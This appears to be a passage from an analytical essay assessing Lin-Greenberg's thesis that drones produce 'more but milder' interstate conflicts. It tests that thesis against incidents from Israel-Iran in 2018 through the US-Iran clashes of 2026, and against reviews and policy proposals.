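### February 2018, step by step

The most violent exchange in the Israeli case began on 10 February 2018, when an Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israeli airspace and an Israeli helicopter shot it down. Iran denied sending the drone. Israeli jets then crossed into Syria and bombed the site from which Israel said Iranian operators had controlled it. Syrian air defences fired at the jets, and one, an F-16, crashed in northern Israel. Both crew members ejected, one with serious injuries. Israel then launched a much larger wave of strikes against Syrian air defences and Iranian positions.

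Lin-Greenberg writes that these strikes reportedly destroyed more than half of Syria's air defences, and Alnajar repeats the figure in his review of the book. But the newspaper report that the dissertation cites gives an Israeli military estimate of nearly half.

The last step supports the argument, because Israel responded most harshly after losing a crewed jet, even though the crew survived. American survey respondents also favoured harsher responses to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot came home safely. But Israel also had a practical reason to attack the air defences, which threatened its future flights over Syria and would have done so even if they had hit a drone.

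The earlier steps fit the theory less well. The dissertation's chapter on Israel starts the story with the F-16 and leaves out the drone. Under the theory, a drone should look like a smaller affront than an inhabited aircraft, and shooting it down should be a contained way of showing displeasure. But Israel shot the drone down and then bombed its operators' base. Two months later, Israel announced that the drone had carried explosives, which may help explain why it treated the intrusion so seriously. The dissertation does warn that armed drones may seem more threatening and that attacks on ground stations could raise the stakes.

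The two losses fit the theory if they are treated separately. Iran is not known to have retaliated for the loss of its drone, while Israel responded heavily to the loss of its jet. Treated as one exchange, they show how a drone flight can endanger crewed aircraft within hours. The exchange is also an example of moral hazard, because Iran probably would not have sent a piloted aircraft on the same mission. Neither side went on to a full-scale war, so escalation stayed under control by Lin-Greenberg's generous standard.

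### A $130 million drone

Iran's downing of a US drone on 20 June 2019 helps separate the effect of an aircraft's cost from the effect of losing its crew. The drone, a US Navy version of the Global Hawk, was worth about $130 million, more than seven times the price of the crewed MC-12 whose loss led all three teams in the wargame to plan strikes. Tensions were already high because Trump had pulled out of the nuclear agreement with Iran, according to The World. If the cost of the aircraft drove retaliation, this loss should have brought a severe response.

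The day after Iran shot down an American drone, Trump said he had called off strikes on three Iranian sites shortly before they were due to begin. He said he had learned that they might kill about 150 people, which he considered out of proportion to shooting down a drone. His reasoning supports the view that lives matter more than money, and he gave weight to Iranian lives too. In his 2022 article, Lin-Greenberg stresses Trump's remark that an American on board would have made "a big, big difference".

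However, the planned strikes show that losing an expensive drone can create strong pressure to retaliate. The World concludes that because the aircraft was a drone, the incident did not start a wider war. Using a drone was probably necessary for the peaceful outcome, but the outcome also depended on a president changing his mind at the last moment.

### Did leaders choose the safe missions?

In his dissertation, Lin-Greenberg writes that he found no case in which major escalation followed an attack on a drone. Critics could accept this and still doubt that the lack of a pilot explains it. If leaders send drones mainly when they want to avoid a fight, or where little is at stake, these incidents would stay small even if the aircraft had pilots.

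Lin-Greenberg points to drone flights near disputed islands and Russian forces. He also replies that the sender does not control the outcome, because the rival may react strongly to a step meant to be limited. He cites a Cold War wargame in which senior American officials used small nuclear weapons in the hope of containing a war, and the Soviet side answered with a massive nuclear attack. This reply shows that good intentions do not guarantee restraint, but choosing safer missions could still affect the average result.

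He has a better answer in the archives. US officials wanted drones for some of the most dangerous flights, deep inside China, a hostile nuclear power, because the danger was too great for crews, so they were not saving drones for safe missions. But other cases in the archives support the critics. At the height of the Cuban missile crisis, Washington relied on crewed aircraft, and when its opening to Beijing was at stake, it grounded the drones. Leaders therefore sometimes chose drones for riskier missions and sometimes avoided using them when the stakes were high, and nobody has measured which effect was larger. The experiments avoid this problem by giving every group the same mission, so they provide stronger evidence for restraint after losses.

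Many of the opponents in these cases were also much weaker than the United States or Israel. Sudan could do little to punish Israel, and Hezbollah and Hamas are not states. Lin-Greenberg's theory is mainly about rivals of similar strength, but only some of the evidence comes from such rivals.

### What drone intelligence did

These cases are the main evidence for two claims in the argument, because the wargames and surveys did not test them directly. The first is that governments can say nothing about a lost drone, which the China flights illustrate well. The second is that intelligence from drones helps prevent larger conflicts, but there is little evidence for this.

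Lin-Greenberg expects drone intelligence to prevent some attacks by showing that a rival is harmless or too strong to attack. Neither his American nor his Israeli chapter describes a leader who dropped a planned attack because of drone intelligence. His 2022 article cites a related proposal by other researchers, "deterrence by detection", in which drones spot an enemy's preparations early enough for the defender to get ready and discourage the attack. Israel's drones had been photographing Egyptian missile sites and gun positions for two years when Egypt and Syria took Israel by surprise in October 1973, which is a reason not to rely on this approach.

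Reconnaissance can steady a tense relationship. After the Cuban missile crisis, American U-2s checked that the Soviet Union was not bringing its missiles back. Since U-2s were crewed, this example shows the benefit of aerial photography in general rather than of drones. Crediting drones would require evidence that they saw something satellites and crewed aircraft could not, or kept watching after a crewed programme would have stopped. The drone flights over China come closest, since they continued after repeated losses.

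The evidence is stronger for the other half of the claim, that drones make strikes more precise. Drones made the 2009 convoy easier to follow, and hitting it in the desert put fewer bystanders at risk than searching for the rockets in Gaza. It is harder to tell whether precision limits the wider conflict. In February 1992 an Israeli drone followed the motorcade of Abbas al-Moussawi, the leader of Hezbollah, in southern Lebanon, only to gather information for a later kidnapping. But the pictures were so good that the army chief, Ehud Barak, got permission to kill him that day. Helicopters destroyed the motorcade, killing Moussawi, his wife, his son and four others. Hezbollah responded by shelling Israel and attacking its embassy in Buenos Aires.

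Lin-Greenberg counts the killing as a mission that drones made possible. He cites analysts who argue that such reprisals kill fewer people than these groups would have killed if Israel had left them alone. That may be true, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the reprisals. The record does show that better intelligence led Israel to turn a surveillance flight into an assassination within a day.

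## Do milder incidents add up to less conflict?

Lin-Greenberg describes the effect of drones as "more but milder conflicts". This leaves open whether drones increase or reduce violence overall, because the greater number of incidents could outweigh their mildness. If drones make incidents four times as common, serious escalations become rarer only if each incident is less than a quarter as likely to escalate. The wargames and surveys give some idea of how much milder the responses become, but they can't show how many extra incidents drones cause.

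Small incidents also do harm even when they don't grow into a wider clash. In this invented example, each one kills five people.

| | With inhabited aircraft | With drones |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 10 | 40 |
| Chance that each one escalates | 10% | 2% |
| Expected wider clashes | 1 | 0.8 |
| Expected deaths if a wider clash kills 500 more people | 550 | 600 |
| Expected deaths if a wider clash kills 5,000 more people | 5,050 | 4,200 |

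In this calculation, drones reduce the number of wider clashes, but they save lives only if those clashes are very deadly. The case for drones is therefore strongest between nuclear-armed rivals, where even a small cut in the chance of a major war could outweigh the harm from many skirmishes. The calculation assumes that earlier incidents don't affect later ones. If losses mount and leaders lose patience, the fortieth incident may be more dangerous than the first.

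### Reviews and awards

Alnajar raises this problem in a book note for the *Journal of Peace Research*. He praises the research as "methodologically ambitious" but objects that Lin-Greenberg's evidence is about individual incidents, while his policy advice reads as if drones reshape whole conflicts. Alnajar thinks drones could lead to more low-level violence rather than less conflict.

Alnajar's objection doesn't affect the finding about restraint after losses. It does undercut the publisher's summary of the book, which claims conclusive proof, though Lin-Greenberg himself does not. Answering the objection would require comparing how often and how badly pairs of rivals clashed before and after they acquired drones.

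Alnajar also thinks the book gives too little weight to Lin-Greenberg's concession that drones narrow the bargaining range, the set of settlements that both rivals prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 to each, and each has an even chance of winning a war that would do 20 worth of damage to each side. Fighting is then worth 30 to each on average (half of 100, minus 20), so both prefer any division that gives each side more than 30. If drones cut the damage to 5, each side holds out for at least 45, and far fewer divisions satisfy both.

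Even a narrow bargaining range contains a deal, so the danger is mainly that rivals will misjudge their chances. Suppose one state thinks it has a 65% chance of winning, while its rival thinks the odds are even. If war costs each side 20, the optimistic state wants at least 45 and its rival will give up as much as 70, so they can settle. If war costs each side 5, the optimistic state wants at least 60 and its rival will give up no more than 55, so they can't settle.

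Better intelligence from drones could bring the two estimates closer together, but the historical cases offer little evidence that it does. The range also narrows only if both governments expect their losses from fighting to stay low. If they think a drone clash will probably grow into a full war, they still have strong reasons to settle.

Schleusener accepts Lin-Greenberg's findings and asks how democracies can hold leaders to account when force costs them so little. He notes that American drone strikes after 2001 moved between military operations and covert action, which different committees of Congress oversee under different rules on secrecy. He wants Congress to:

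- let legal powers to use semiautonomous lethal weapons expire unless it renews them every two years;
- make agencies certify publicly, before they deploy a new remote or AI-enabled system, how they will prevent civilian harm, with an independent inspector general checking the certificates;
- require a named person to authorise each lethal action by a remote or autonomous system and record the reasons;
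- require prompt public reports when the government uses force against civilian vessels or armed groups at sea.

These rules would limit how often incidents happen by restoring the political consequences of using force. They would bind only the United States, so they would do little to restrain its rival in a crisis.

Four political scientists praise Lin-Greenberg's book on its sales page. One of them, Matthew Fuhrmann, writes that it "convincingly demonstrates" that drones control escalation. Publishers choose such endorsements to promote a book, so they are weaker evidence than reviews. Two awards are better evidence of how specialists regard the book. In 2026 it won the best book award of the American Political Science Association's (APSA) Foreign Policy Section. It also shared the Conflict Processes Section's award with Rachel Myrick's *Polarization and International Politics*, according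 to APSA's *Conflict Processes Section Award Recipients*.

### Russian drones over Poland and jets over Estonia

Alnajar's last complaint is that the book's systematic case studies stop in May 2022. Several later events provide a rough test of individual steps in the argument.

In September 2025 at least 19 Russian drones entered Poland, and Polish and allied forces shot down up to four of them. *A Three-Body Problem* (Graef and Oliker, 2025) describes this as the first time NATO destroyed Russian drones over a member state. None of the drones turned out to be armed. Ten days later three Russian fighter jets flew about 10 kilometres into Estonian airspace and stayed for 12 minutes. NATO aircraft intercepted them but did not fire, and Estonia's military chief later said that shooting them down might have been a strategic mistake.

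The contrast fits the prediction that states fire on drones more readily than on inhabited aircraft. Moscow's response also fits. Moscow denied sending the drones, said it was open to a joint investigation, and is not known to have retaliated for those it lost.

But the two intrusions differed in other ways. The drones flew deep into Poland in unusual numbers, while the jets stayed over the Gulf of Finland. War on the Rocks' *No Cause for Alarm* (2025) also points out that NATO already had well-practised procedures for jets but lacked good defences against drones. Before that September, NATO members usually tracked intruding drones and sent a diplomatic protest instead of firing on them.

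The political reaction fits the theory less well. If a drone is less of an affront than a piloted aircraft, Poland should have reacted more calmly than Estonia. Instead, both governments called for formal consultations with their NATO allies and took the matter to the UN Security Council. Donald Tusk, the Polish prime minister, said his country was closer to open conflict than at any time since the Second World War. In *Russia Tests NATO With Poland Drone Breach*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview, two analysts listed support for a Ukrainian attack on Russian drone factories among NATO's options. NATO took the much milder step of sending more aircraft to patrol its eastern border.

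Drones can also make it harder to know whom to blame. That autumn, reports of drones disrupted several European airports, and many people suspected Russia. Graef and Oliker write that later investigations did not clearly link Russia to the disruptions, and that some of the objects were not drones. Lin-Greenberg stresses that governments can stay silent about a drone incident. But uncertainty about who was responsible could also lead a government to retaliate against a state that had done nothing.

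### India and Pakistan in May 2025

India and Pakistan are closer to the kind of rivals the theory describes, since both have nuclear weapons and can do each other serious harm. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir on 7 May 2025. The two countries then fought for four days and, by their own accounts, launched hundreds of drones.

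Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) finds no evidence that either country flew crewed aircraft into the other's airspace, a sign that both saw air defences as a serious danger. Drones did cross the border, which supports the claim that they give states a wider choice of missions. But both countries also had missiles that could cross the border, so drones were not their only way to strike without risking a crew.

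The drones' effect on escalation is harder to judge. According to Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war*, neither military reacted to them with extreme alarm. The article places drones in a "murky middle ground" between artillery fire, which is common along the dividing line in Kashmir, and ballistic missiles, which might be a step towards nuclear war. This resembles Lin-Greenberg's new rung on the escalation ladder, but such a rung helps to control escalation only if both sides agree on how serious a step using drones is.

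In this case, milder incidents might not have added up to less conflict. Both militaries sent drones to probe air defences, and a commander whose radars are under attack may expect a larger assault to follow. Officials on both sides also used the words "missiles" and "drones" loosely. The Stimson Center concludes that both governments tried to limit escalation, but that each was sometimes surprised by the other's choices and probably saw some replies as escalatory rather than proportional.

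Drones did not prevent the fighting from escalating. India used cruise missiles on the first day. By 10 May Pakistan had fired ballistic missiles, and India had struck air bases, including one near the Pakistani army's headquarters. American diplomacy then helped bring about a ceasefire. Fewer than 200 people appear to have died, so the crisis stayed short of a major war, but there is no way to tell how much drones contributed to that.

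The fighting also complicates the argument about silence, because governments can sometimes keep quiet about losing a crewed aircraft too, at least until a crisis has passed, as long as the rival has no prisoner to display. India probably lost several jets on the first day, all of them over its own territory. Officials at first neither confirmed nor denied the losses, though they said that no pilots were lost. India's top general, Anil Chauhan, did not acknowledge that it had lost jets until 31 May, three weeks after the ceasefire.

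### An American drone and an American helicopter in 2026

In 2026 the United States lost a drone and a crewed aircraft to Iran about nine days apart. The United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran on 28 February, and a truce had begun in April.

At the end of May, Iran shot down an American MQ-1. Four teams in Lin-Greenberg's wargame lost the same type of drone, and none of them recommended strikes. After the real loss, the United States bombed air defences and a drone control station in Iran, according to *U.S. Defends, Disables Threats in Response to Iranian Aggression* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the American military command for the Middle East. Iran then fired ballistic missiles towards bases in Kuwait that housed American troops, and US forces shot the missiles down. Gambrell (2026) reports in *U.S. bombs Iranian military sites and downs missiles Tehran fired at troops*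 that peace talks continued.

On 8 June an American Apache helicopter went down near the Strait of Hormuz. An American official said it had collided with an Iranian drone, perhaps by accident, according to KSL's *US and Iran launch airstrikes after Trump blames Tehran*. An uncrewed boat rescued both crew members, who were unhurt.

President Trump first called the incident "no big deal", then said the United States had to respond. American jets hit 20 targets in about four hours, according to the Washington Examiner's *After four hours of retaliatory strikes, 20 targets* (2026), and struck again the next night. Iran attacked countries that hosted American forces.

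The United States apparently responded more heavily to losing the helicopter than to losing the drone, even though the helicopter's crew survived. American survey respondents made a similar distinction between losing a drone and losing an inhabited aircraft whose pilot came home. But the responses differed in degree rather than kind, since after both losses the United States bombed similar kinds of targets and Iran fired back. In his dissertation, Lin-Greenberg expected a state that kept losing drones to retaliate in kind at worst, but the United States went further by bombing sites on Iranian soil.

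Several other things could explain the heavier response in June. The helicopter loss came second, after more clashes, as did the loss of the Russian jet in 2015. Iran and Israel had exchanged fire the day before. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said the second night of strikes was meant to help secure the deal Trump wanted, according to Associated Press' *U.S. military says it has begun striking 'multiple targets' in Iran* (2026).

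The response to the drone loss is also an imperfect test. The United States said it was also responding to other Iranian actions, including a threat to ships from two attack drones. And the loss came during a truce, after the two countries had been bombing each other, rather than in a crisis short of war.

An incident from before the war fits the theory better. In early February, an American jet shot down an Iranian drone that was approaching an aircraft carrier. The White House said planned talks would still go ahead (Toropin and Amiri, *US shoots down Iranian drone that 'aggressively' approached an aircraft carrier*). The incident stayed small, although war began later that month.

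The truce also shows the problem of frequency. In late May, American forces shot down four Iranian attack drones and bombed a control station that they said was about to launch a fifth. Axios' *U.S., Iran in fresh clashes amid peace talks* (2026) reports that this was the second such clash in 48 hours. On 5 June, American forces shot down four more drones and struck radar sites, according to Associated Press' *US military shot down Iranian drones launched toward Strait of Hormuz* (2026). On 27 June, they struck again after a drone hit an oil tanker, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces Conduct Additional Strikes After Iran's Latest Commercial Ship Attack* (2026). American statements called several of these strikes "measured" or "proportional", and each may have been limited, but together they amounted to repeated bombing during a truce.

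Losing a crew can also restrain violence for a time. When Iran shot down an American F-15E fighter in April, American special forces entered Iran and rescued one of the two crew members. Israel cancelled strikes to avoid hampering the search for the other, according to Axios' *U.S. fighter jet shot down in Iran* (2026).

### Mass drone attacks

Many drones in recent wars are one-way weapons, which destroy themselves when they hit a target. They do much the same job as missiles, whereas Lin-Greenberg's argument was meant to explain drones that replace inhabited aircraft. The owner of a one-way drone expects to lose it, so it means little if the owner does not retaliate for the loss. The other side's response depends mostly on what the drone hits.

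Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024 belongs in this group. According to Alnajar, the book gives it a single sentence. Israel responded with only a limited strike, which fits the claim that drone attacks offend a state's honour less. But Iran had fired missiles along with the drones, and Israel and its allies had shot down nearly all of them. The low damage explains Israel's restraint at least as well as the lack of pilots does.

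During the 2026 war, Iran fired thousands of one-way drones at Israel, American bases and other countries in the region. One drone attack killed six American service members, according to CFR's *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran*. Drones can also endanger aircrews indirectly. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* reports that Kuwaiti air defences, faced with crowded skies, shot down three American F-15Es by mistake.

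These attacks, like Russia's bombardment of Ukrainian cities, don't refute an argument about lost reconnaissance drones, but any overall assessment of drones has to include the people they kill.

### Export restrictions and autonomy

Lin-Greenberg suggests that governments reconsider their restrictions on drone exports. Selling drones might make clashes less dangerous if the buyer would otherwise send inhabited aircraft against its neighbour, but it could add new clashes if the buyer would otherwise send nothing. Alnajar complains that the book's caveats here omit the narrower bargaining range, which Lin-Greenberg conceded three pages earlier.

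The advice therefore looks most convincing for unarmed reconnaissance drones sold to a state that already patrols a disputed border with crewed aircraft, and least convincing for one-way attack drones. Military drones are already widespread, so a buyer that one supplier refuses may well find another. That weakens the case for restrictions, but it doesn't show that exports make crises safer.

Lin-Greenberg told MIT News that what will happen as drones become more autonomous remains an open question. Governments now have some reason to assume that a person chose a drone's route and target. If software makes more of those choices, a government could blame an intrusion on a malfunction, and its rival would find it harder to judge whether that was true.

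Autonomy could also remove a target for limited retaliation. In 2026 the United States repeatedly bombed the ground stations that controlled Iranian drones. If the drones had not needed those stations, the United States would have had to either strike other targets, such as launch sites, factories or commanders, or not retaliate.
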